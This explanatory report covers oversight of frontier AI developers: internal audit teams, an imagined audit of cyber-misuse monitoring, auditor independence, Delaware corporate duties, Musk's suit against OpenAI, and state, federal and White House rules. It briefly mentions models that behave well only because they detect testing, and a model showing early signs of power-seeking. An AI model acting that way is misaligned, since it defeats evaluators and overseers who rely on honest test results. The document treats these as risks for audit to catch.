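Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, gives some reason to think structure matters. According to the studies cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter, these companies do fairly well financially, and keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's managers helps protect the mission. OpenAI has little such separation, because its two boards have nearly the same members. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but the law gives them little protection from commercial pressure.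 Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and certain long-term, large stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Stockholders might well sue trustees who harmed the business but have little reason to sue those who let it take profitable risks.

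## The view that every frontier developer needs an internal audit function

A board that wants to resist commercial pressure needs to know when a safeguard is failing. Jonas Schuett argues that it cannot rely on managers to tell it, because they may gain from a quick release. He therefore thinks every company training frontier models should have an internal audit team. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) first addressed this argument to companies whose stated goal is AGI. Schuett counted Anthropic among them, although the company avoids the term. A later version in the journal *Risk Analysis* extended the argument to all frontier model developers.

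This made the argument less dependent on a company's mission. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer needs to know that the safeguards work, even if it doesn't hope to build AGI.

### Why frontier developers need auditors

Schuett starts from five problems. Developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do, and sometimes discover a dangerous ability long after release. They also cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, because users find ways around its safeguards. Dangerous abilities can spread quickly if rivals reproduce a model or thieves steal its weights, the numbers needed to run it. The risks are hard to estimate because many have no precedent. Finally, Schuett thought the developers neglected ordinary risk governance, because he saw no sign that they had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal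 audit team. That point is partly out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now have board committees for risk.

Auditors cannot make models predictable or safeguards unbreakable. They can check how well the responsible staff deal with these problems, which is the first of four benefits that Schuett claimed in 2023. He later gave four reasons why a developer's own model evaluations might mislead it, and suggested what an auditor could do about each:

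- Staff may never test for a certain ability. Auditors can examine how they choose their tests and ask what other developers test for.
- A result from the laboratory may not hold in the real world. Auditors can try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how much to trust them.
- The people who build a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result. Auditors can sit in on the discussion and challenge them.
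- A model might behave well only because it has detected the test. Auditors with enough technical skill can test for deception themselves.

The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. If a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, its staff have a strong reason to find them adequate, because a pause would hurt the company so much.

The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, whose members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them before they dismissed him in November 2023. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. A routine audit of safeguards might not have covered what a chief executive tells the board, but the directors could have asked the internal auditors questions.

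Third, auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the head of research and can take the case to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, she would not have to reveal secrets to an outsider. Internal auditors do not usually have this role, and it would work only if employees trusted them to protect whistleblowers.

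The fourth benefit, a reputation for responsibility, is the weakest. Schuett thought that the first developer to set up a team would get most of the good publicity. But in his earlier article on the three lines model, he doubted that most people outside a company, or even most employees, would know enough about such arrangements to be impressed. Legal protection is a more practical benefit. If someone sued over harm from a model, executives could point to the audit team as evidence that they had taken proper care. But if they had ignored one of the team's written findings, that finding would be evidence against them, so a nervous executive might prefer not to have it at all.

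In a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that AGI companies should have an internal audit team. The result suggests the idea is uncontroversial among people who know the field, but it is not evidence that such teams work.

### The limits Schuett concedes

Internal auditors would delay model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the developer. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion. But everyone could see Bard's mistakes, and a developer has much less financial reason to look for a fault that might harm strangers years later.

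The benefits also depend on the auditors' expertise, methods and working conditions. Few people know both AI and internal audit, and Schuett notes that there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Research on audits of computer systems suggests that auditors need enough time, support from senior managers, and quick and honest answers from the staff they audit. None of these is easy to get at a company that is rushing to release a model, with tension between its product and safety teams.

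In the later version, Schuett added the risk that senior managers would capture the team by using informal influence over auditors who were officially independent. He also stopped listing thin evidence as a limitation. In 2023 he had called the benefits "somewhat speculative" because studies from other industries measured different things and might not apply to AI. That caution still seems right, since the later version also cites no study of an internal audit team at a frontier developer.

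Schuett expects internal audit to be worth its financial cost, and suggests starting with a head of audit and two full-time auditors. He also warns that it is only one layer of defence. He doubts that people inside a developer would rely on it too much. That is plausible, but investors and officials who know only that an audit team exists might.

### Large companies and research laboratories

Schuett says large technology companies, which already have internal audit departments, should "bring AI to internal audit" by creating a group within the department or making some of its members responsible for AI. He advises them against a separate AI audit team. Medium-sized research laboratories should "bring internal audit to AI" by creating an internal audit team or giving at least one person the task.

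The large companies have an advantage because their auditors already report to the board and have a right to see records. But auditors who have spent their careers on accounts and lawsuits may not recognise a badly designed test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and they must divide their time between AI safeguards and financial controls. A laboratory can build its team around the most severe risks, but the new auditors must first persuade engineers who have never been audited to cooperate. Because both routes have drawbacks, Schuett recommends hiring a mixture of professional auditors and AI specialists.

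The existence of an internal audit department is weak evidence of good oversight if outsiders cannot tell what the auditors check. Microsoft states that its safety framework is subject to "independent internal audit", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it only half marks for this because it was unclear whether the auditors checked that the risk controls worked or only that staff followed the framework's procedures.

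Schuett classed DeepMind and OpenAI as medium-sized laboratories, though he admitted that the boundary between his two groups was blurry. OpenAI and Anthropic are now far too large for that description, but his advice to create an internal audit team still applies to any company without one. Google DeepMind needs his advice for both groups, because Alphabet can supply experienced auditors but they need colleagues who understand the laboratory's work.

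### What to audit, who should do it and how often

Schuett left many practical questions open. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses four of them. The first is what to audit, and the paper distinguishes three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | What they can miss | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
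| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate and filters block harmful answers | Theft of the model | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security and the response to incidents | How dangerous the model is in the first place | More slowly |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, what they know and whether they follow the safety framework | Technical controls that fail in practice | Slowest |

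Of the three levels of audit, model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and interfere most with releases. Gomez and colleagues find that auditing systems and governance gives broader and longer-lasting coverage. Covering all three levels is the most reliable and most expensive option. A new team would do well to start with systems and governance, since outside testers already examine models but rarely examine how the company runs its safeguards.

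The second question is whether employees or outsiders should do the internal audit work. Employees know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company and must receive sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists where needed. A company can also change the mix over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

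Deciding how often to audit is harder in AI than in banking. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. According to Gomez and colleagues, major AI models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a baseline, with more frequent ones for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. A rapid review of a new danger takes six to eight weeks, which would fit between releases. Automated tools can monitor some systems continuously, but someone must then check that the tools work. Too many audits would take safety staff away from their work, so it makes sense to update the audit plan often but repeat full audits selectively.

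The fourth question is what secret information auditors should see. Gomez and colleagues see little reason to keep policies and organisation charts from them. Internal procedures are more sensitive, because a description of a safeguard can help someone get around it. Interviews and incident records show what staff do, so without them auditors can judge only how a control should work. Model weights and detailed test results are the most dangerous to leak, so auditors could examine them in a secure room where copying is impossible, or for a limited time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had limited access of this kind to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models. Auditors who are refused the technical evidence they need should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance".

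The staff time needed depends heavily on how deep the audits go. Schuett imagines two people spending two to four weeks on each audit, or about 20 to 40 working days in total. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 80 to 100 days for each. Two full-time auditors have perhaps 440 working days a year between them, enough for at least 11 audits on Schuett's figures but only four or five on Gomez and colleagues'. Their example also lists five controls to audit for a single risk, the misuse of a model for cyberattacks, so auditing that risk at this depth would take Schuett's starting team about a year.

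### An imagined audit

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will take no more than 24 hours to review any conversation flagged as a possible cyberattack, and will suspend the account if they confirm the suspicion. The company relies on this promise to justify releasing a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It gives misuse for cyberattacks its highest risk rating, and nobody independent has checked this control. The head of internal audit therefore adds it to the yearly audit plan, which the board's audit committee approves.

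She assigns two auditors for four weeks and asks them whether the company keeps its promise and whether the promise is good enough. They begin by requesting evidence:

| Evidence | What it can tell the auditors |
|---|---|
| The policy on suspending accounts | Who has the authority to act |
| The reviewers' instructions and the rules on keeping data | How the review should work |
| Interviews with reviewers, including those on weekend shifts | How the review works in practice |
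| The monitoring system's original log, in a secure room | When each flag appeared and when somebody opened it |

The log contains 3,000 flags from the past six months. The auditors choose 60 at random from the log rather than from the reviewers' own list, which might leave out flags that nobody opened. If 5% of all flags had gone unreviewed, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.95^60), compared with 28% for a sample of 25.

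The auditors do not reveal which cases they have chosen until they have copied the records, so that staff cannot give those cases special attention beforehand. Aobdia's *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* found that partners at large accounting firms could often predict which of their audits the firm would inspect, and that their teams concentrated their effort on those audits.

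Staff missed the review deadline for 12 of the 60 sampled flags, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the share among all 3,000 flags is probably between 12% and 32%, or roughly 350 to 950 flags. Seven of the 12 came in at weekends, when one person covers everything. The other five concerned large business customers. Under an unwritten practice that a reviewer describes in an interview, such flags go first to the sales team, which asks the customer for an explanation.

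The auditors then stage a mock attack from a test account on a Saturday evening, and nobody opens the resulting flag until Monday morning. They also cannot judge most of the decisions that were made on time, because the company deletes conversations after 30 days. Gomez and colleagues include a similar gap in their sample finding and recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, such as for 90 days.

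The auditors show a draft to the managers concerned. The head of sales objects that these customers are security firms testing their own systems. The auditors check and find that this is true of four of the five, but the fifth never replied. They add the objection to the report but keep the rating of "high", because the framework makes no exception for large customers.

The head of audit sends the audit committee a two-page report and copies the chief executive. She recommends a second weekend reviewer, an end to the detour through sales and a 90-day limit on deleting flagged conversations, and names a manager and a deadline for each fix. She offers only limited assurance about the quality of past decisions. She warns that the 24-hour deadline may be too long, since an automated attack could be over in an hour. Without that warning, the directors might think meeting the deadline would solve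 the problem.

The chief executive wants to release a more capable model in three weeks and make the repairs afterwards. The directors could accept the risk, but they decide that the new model must wait until the company can suspend suspicious accounts automatically while a person reviews them. Three months later, the auditors test another 60 flags. Staff reviewed 59 in time, but the other was late after again going through sales. The auditors confirm that the weekend problem is solved but keep the sales problem open, and the committee will see it at every meeting until the auditors have tested the repair.

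This audit needed no new science, and most of the work would be familiar to a bank auditor. Judging whether the monitoring system flagged the right conversations would have been much harder, and the auditors would have needed AI specialists to do it.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on internal audit comes from studies of company accounts and executive misconduct, where researchers can count failures. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) studied 617 American firms between 2000 and 2009. He scored their audit teams on qualities such as experience, training, size and relationship with the audit committee, then looked for credible allegations of fraud, bribery and similar acts by executives. In any given year, 9.9% of the firms had such a case. A firm whose audit team scored one standard deviation above average was about 2.3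 percentage points less likely to have one, even after Ege accounted for the quality of its board and outside auditors.

That is a reduction of nearly a quarter, which is large for one team but leaves most of the misconduct in place. The study cannot prove that better auditors caused the reduction, since honest executives may also be more willing to pay for good auditors. It also compares better teams with worse ones, so it provides little evidence about the effect of creating a team where none existed. The small German survey of audited and unaudited units is more relevant to that question, but it measured only perceptions.

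Ege found that the auditors' competence was linked to less misconduct, but their objectivity was not. Firms caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors. For *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies. They measured each team's independence by comparing the audit committee's influence over it with management's, and its competence by its average hourly cost. They found that neither competence nor independence improved financial reporting without the other, whereas Ege's results might suggest that a frontier developer should worry more about skill than independence.

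The difference may come partly from how the researchers measured independence. Abbott and colleagues cite earlier work in which 96% of heads of internal audit agreed that they reported to the audit committee. A formal reporting line that nearly every company has cannot explain why some audits work better than others. Their measure of actual influence seems more useful, and independence does matter on that measure.

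Abbott and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on financial reporting as mixed. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, initially found that better internal audit went with more abnormal accruals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Abnormal accruals are unusual gaps between reported profit and cash received, and they can be a sign of manipulation. Companies with weak accounts might invest in better auditors, which would explain the result even if those auditors help.

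Internal audit also does not prevent every disaster. Equifax, an American credit agency, had a huge data breach in 2017 after it failed to repair known flaws in its software, even though it had written policies and a register of risks. Gomez and colleagues also cite Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, where audits of day-to-day work found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Both companies were listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which has required an internal audit function since 2006. Their auditors may have missed the problems. They may instead have reported them to people who did nothing, which more auditors would not fix.

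Judging by the evidence overall, skilled auditors with real independence probably reduce the kinds of failure that companies already understand. It is unknown whether they would do as well with dangerous AI, because an auditor can check an invoice against a bank statement but has no comparable record for checking what a model might do.

### Can a team paid by the company be independent?

Internal auditors depend on the developer for their salaries, but the developer would also pay most of the alternatives. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to serve as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant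 business with the developer they assess. An in-house auditor has no consulting contract to lose, but she still depends on the developer for her job.

Outsiders also tend to see less than internal auditors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four organisations would assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In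 the imagined audit, restrictions like these could have kept the auditors from learning about the detour through sales.

Independence therefore depends less on who pays the auditor than on who can punish the auditor for an unwelcome finding. If the chief executive sets the audit team's budget and decides on promotions, reporting to the board does little to make the team independent. Abbott and colleagues identify two further threats. If the company uses the audit team to train future managers, auditors may go easy on managers they hope to work for soon. And if outsiders do much of the work, in-house auditors may fear for their jobs. The mixed team that Gomez and colleagues recommend carries this second risk, so the board should decide how much work goes to outsiders.

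The first threat comes with a possible benefit. Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of management's internal audit experience on earnings management*, found a benefit when managers had worked in internal audit, in an area of profit manipulation that is hard for others to detect. A developer might want some of its future research leaders to spend time as auditors. To protect the audits, it could have these people assist while permanent auditors decide on the findings, and keep them off audits of teams they hope to join.

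Paying auditors in shares is a bigger problem at a frontier developer than in most industries. An auditor with a large holding would lose money if her finding delayed an important model. The company could pay auditors well in cash instead, but it might then struggle to hire AI specialists, because rivals offer them shares. Belief in the mission could also affect an auditor's judgment. Schuett wants auditors to care deeply about the company's mission, but an auditor who agrees that a careless rival must not build AGI first may be reluctant to report a problem if doing so would delay the company's work.

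Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that a company's overseers need funding that the company cannot take back, control over their own membership, and the power to make binding decisions. Internal auditors do not need binding power, because directors can act on their findings, but the other two protections could be adapted for them. The audit committee could fix the audit budget for several years and have sole power to appoint or dismiss the head of audit, who would choose her own staff.

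OpenAI and Anthropic could go further than an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's head of audit could report to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as well as to the company's audit committee, so that a finding about a safeguard reaches the people who can halt a release. Anthropic could require the trustees' consent before dismissing its head of audit. Alphabet has no nonprofit or trust that could fill either role.

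With such protections, a team paid by the company could be independent enough to find faults and report them to directors, but not fully independent of the directors themselves. The directors approve the audit plan, can ignore findings, and decide whether the auditors may share a report outside the company. Schuett suggests having outsiders review the audit team every two or three years, which would help if the auditors were incompetent but not if the board didn't want to hear about problems.

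Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes outside audits, thinks the public needs more than internal audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports his complaint that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". Schuett does not really disagree, since he sees outside auditors as a complement to internal ones. He thinks regulation will eventually be necessary because a developer can decline to set up an internal audit team.

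## The view that oversight must be required from outside

People who want the law to require oversight start from Schuett's point that a developer can decline to set up an internal audit team. They argue that a voluntary check is easy to keep while it places little burden on the developer, but that once it would hold back a valuable model, the people who can suspend it are often the same people who want the release. Tallarita and Brundage also doubt that developers can govern themselves.

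A legal requirement would also address competitive pressure. A company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival, but if every developer must pass the same audit, accepting it puts none of them at a disadvantage. This argument applies even to leaders who sincerely want checks, so it doesn't depend on Lévesque's claim that financial interests always prevail.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets very few outsiders hold a company to the mission in its charter. New laws might be unnecessary if outsiders could already do this.

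### Shareholders and the balancing duty

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets only shareholders sue over a PBC's duty to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

OpenAI is still private, and 2% of its shares would be worth about $17 billion at Sacra's valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic's shareholders would have needed about $30 billion in shares under the 2% rule, at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need $2 million in shares, which many investment funds and some individuals could hold.

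The bodies that protect the missions gain little from this right to sue. Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share with no claim on profits, so it almost certainly owns too little to sue and must rely on its votes. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough, but it would be suing directors it appoints, nine of whom also sit on its own board.

Even when shareholders get to court, the standard is lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is "informed and disinterested" and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Most model releases would pass, because a sensible person could nearly always argue that the benefits outweighed the dangers. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith unless the charter says otherwise, so a company can usually protect its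 directors from paying damages.

Directors must weigh the interests of people affected by the company but owe those people no duty. Someone injured by a weapon that a stranger built with Claude's help might sue Anthropic for the injury, but could not sue its directors for balancing her safety badly against profit.

Directors have some reason to want internal audit, because their decisions must be informed. In the example of the loosened filter, shareholders could argue that directors who relied on the March result, without asking whether anyone had checked it since, were not properly informed. An auditor's report would help the directors answer that charge. But shareholders rarely gain by complaining that a company released a profitable model too early. They are more likely to sue after an accident has hurt the share price, or because the company gave up profits for safety.

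The Delaware Code also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to report every year.

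Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, it could measure the benefit of AI by the number of hospitals using its model and leave out safeguards. The company need not publish the statement or have anyone check it, but its charter or bylaws may require it to publish the statement, use a standard set by an outside body, or get regular certification from one. A PBC could therefore commit itself to outside assurance without any new law, and a later board would have to change the charter or bylaws to end that commitment.

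### Directors' duty to monitor serious risks

Delaware courts also require directors of both ordinary corporations and PBCs to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. The 2% and $2 million thresholds apply only to suits over the balancing duty, so a smaller shareholder can bring a monitoring claim on the company's behalf.

The best-known modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people in 2015, and the company had to recall all its products. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, although managers had received worrying test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors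 over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board's audit committee concentrated on financial risks and that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety.

A frontier developer's directors should take these cases seriously. Model safety is at least as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, and directors who hear about safeguards only when management chooses to raise them would be in a weak position. An internal audit team that regularly reports to the board is good evidence that the directors tried to monitor safety. It also makes it harder for directors who ignored a written finding to claim that they weren't warned.

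The duty is still much weaker than a requirement to have internal auditors. Plaintiffs must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no real effort to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. A poor system can be enough to protect the directors. Any damages go to the company, not the victims, and suits usually come after a disaster.

New safety laws would strengthen this duty. Delaware courts do not let directors knowingly break the law for profit. Once a statute requires a safeguard, directors who ignore reports of violations could therefore be sued for disloyalty. A rule enforced by a regulator can thus give directors a personal reason to want accurate internal reports.

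### Attorneys general

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could therefore demand concessions when OpenAI restructured, and California's has since sued both the Foundation and the company.

Attorneys general act as outside supervisors of OpenAI's mission because of its nonprofit origins, though they also have many other charities and companies to watch. They have no comparable role at Anthropic or Alphabet, which no charity controls, but they can still enforce consumer protection and AI safety laws against either company.

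### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have shown whether a donor can enforce a nonprofit's mission. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

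OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims without deciding whether a charitable trust existed. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026).

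The two sides disagreed about when the time limit began. According to the Daily Journal (2026), OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and that it created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said ended the cap on profits. (OpenAI exchanged the capped rights for ordinary shares only in 2025.) The judge twice refused to end the case before trial because the dispute was about facts. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims. Musk said he would appeal.

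The outcome shows why it is hard to sue over a mission that changes gradually, as in the drift described in the Harvard Law Review chapter. A donor who sues after the first small step may struggle to prove that the company has abandoned its purpose, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue.

The suit also depended on an unusual plaintiff. Musk is a billionaire who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. Musk's motives would not make his legal argument wrong, but the public can hardly rely on a competitor to bring such cases at the right moment. The trial still helped outsiders by producing testimony from Kolter about delayed releases and from Taylor about the Foundation's role.

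### Rules that create demand for audits

Legislators can impose duties on companies directly, which avoids the question of who may enforce a mission. The main rules differ in how much they regulate a company's internal workings.

| Rule | Whom it covers | From when | Main requirement for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | August 2025, with fines under the underlying law possible from August 2026 | Assign responsibility for risk, including assurance to the board |
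| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year |

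The EU's code comes closest to requiring internal audit. It calls for companies to decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board that the work is adequate. This is very similar to the three lines model. For the assurance role, the code suggests a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". That wording is loose enough that a company could give the job to a committee that meets occasionally and has no staff of its own.

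OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. At Anthropic's October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. A signatory without any internal assurance would find it harder to show that it had met its duties under the Act, though lacking an audit team would not itself be grounds for a fine.

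SB 53 does not require an audit, but a large developer's framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law's whistleblower provisions may do more to inform directors. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. They must also share those reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. An engineer's concern can therefore reach the board even if the company has no internal auditors.

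California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven minutes at its October revenue rate, so publicity and the threat to directors probably matter more than the fine. SB 53 also lets each company write much of the rule that the state enforces. OpenAI, for example, left its Safety Advisory Group's duties out of the framework it wrote for the law. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

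Unlike the other three rules, the Illinois rule will require an independent audit of developers each year from 2028, whether or not their managers want to know the results. This could also increase demand for internal audit. A company that expects an outside audit has good reason to find its faults first, and outside auditors can work faster if an internal team has already tested the controls and kept the evidence. But a company could instead treat the annual audit as a substitute for an internal team.

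California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 requires them to enrol with a state agency, which publishes information about them and takes reports of misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, lets the state designate private organisations to certify developers, which then gain some legal protection in lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Such laws help developers and regulators identify competent auditors, but they do not by themselves require anyone to hire one.

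### The proposal in Congress

A federal bill, published in draft in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, could replace much of this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan and would have full access to its records, staff and systems, which is much more access than OpenAI has given Apollo Research's assessors.

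The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, including helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, and acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year. That would still be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but it is far harder to ignore than SB 53's fine.

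Lawmakers introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits, incident reports and risk management that vary with the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic colleague, thought auditing could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported it.

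But the bill would take power from the states. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The June draft would also have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI, after which both the freeze and the federal audit duty would expire unless Congress renewed them. Replacing Illinois's yearly audit with a full-access audit every six months would be good for safety while it lasted, but the trade would be a bad one if later amendments weakened the audits and kept the freeze.

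### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while Congress was considering a law, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

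The accord has four layers, which correspond fairly closely to the three lines model and the board above it.

| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three lines model | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and prevent unintended hacking | First line, with some second-line monitoring | How strict the controls must be |
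| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Third line if the team is independent of management, otherwise second | Who can set the team's budget or dismiss its head |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside the company, so not one of the three lines | What the outsider may see and which criteria apply |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | The board that the three lines serve | Whether the committee can halt a release |

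The internal team is the most important layer for internal audit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitment to "empower" a team that ensures the controls work. The fourth layer refers to "internal and external auditors" who report to the board committee, so this team is probably meant to be internal audit. But the text does not require the team to be independent of senior managers, although it requires this of the external auditor and the committee. A company could give the job to a risk team under the chief executive, which would then check controls it had helped to design.

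The phrase "auditor or evaluator" creates a similar gap, because a model evaluation can miss a failing control, as in the loosened-filter example.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies instead agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These standards could be useful, since the companies know the technology best, but the companies would be tested against standards they set themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

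The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In the meantime, existing law may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls, the commission could plausibly treat the statement as deceptive.

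The government has followed up at least once. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the signatories and agreed dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

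The accord's dates make it easier to check, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed criteria to apply. The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", whereas the accord is about whether controls work. A company that hired a firm only to test its models might meet the deadline without any audit of its controls.

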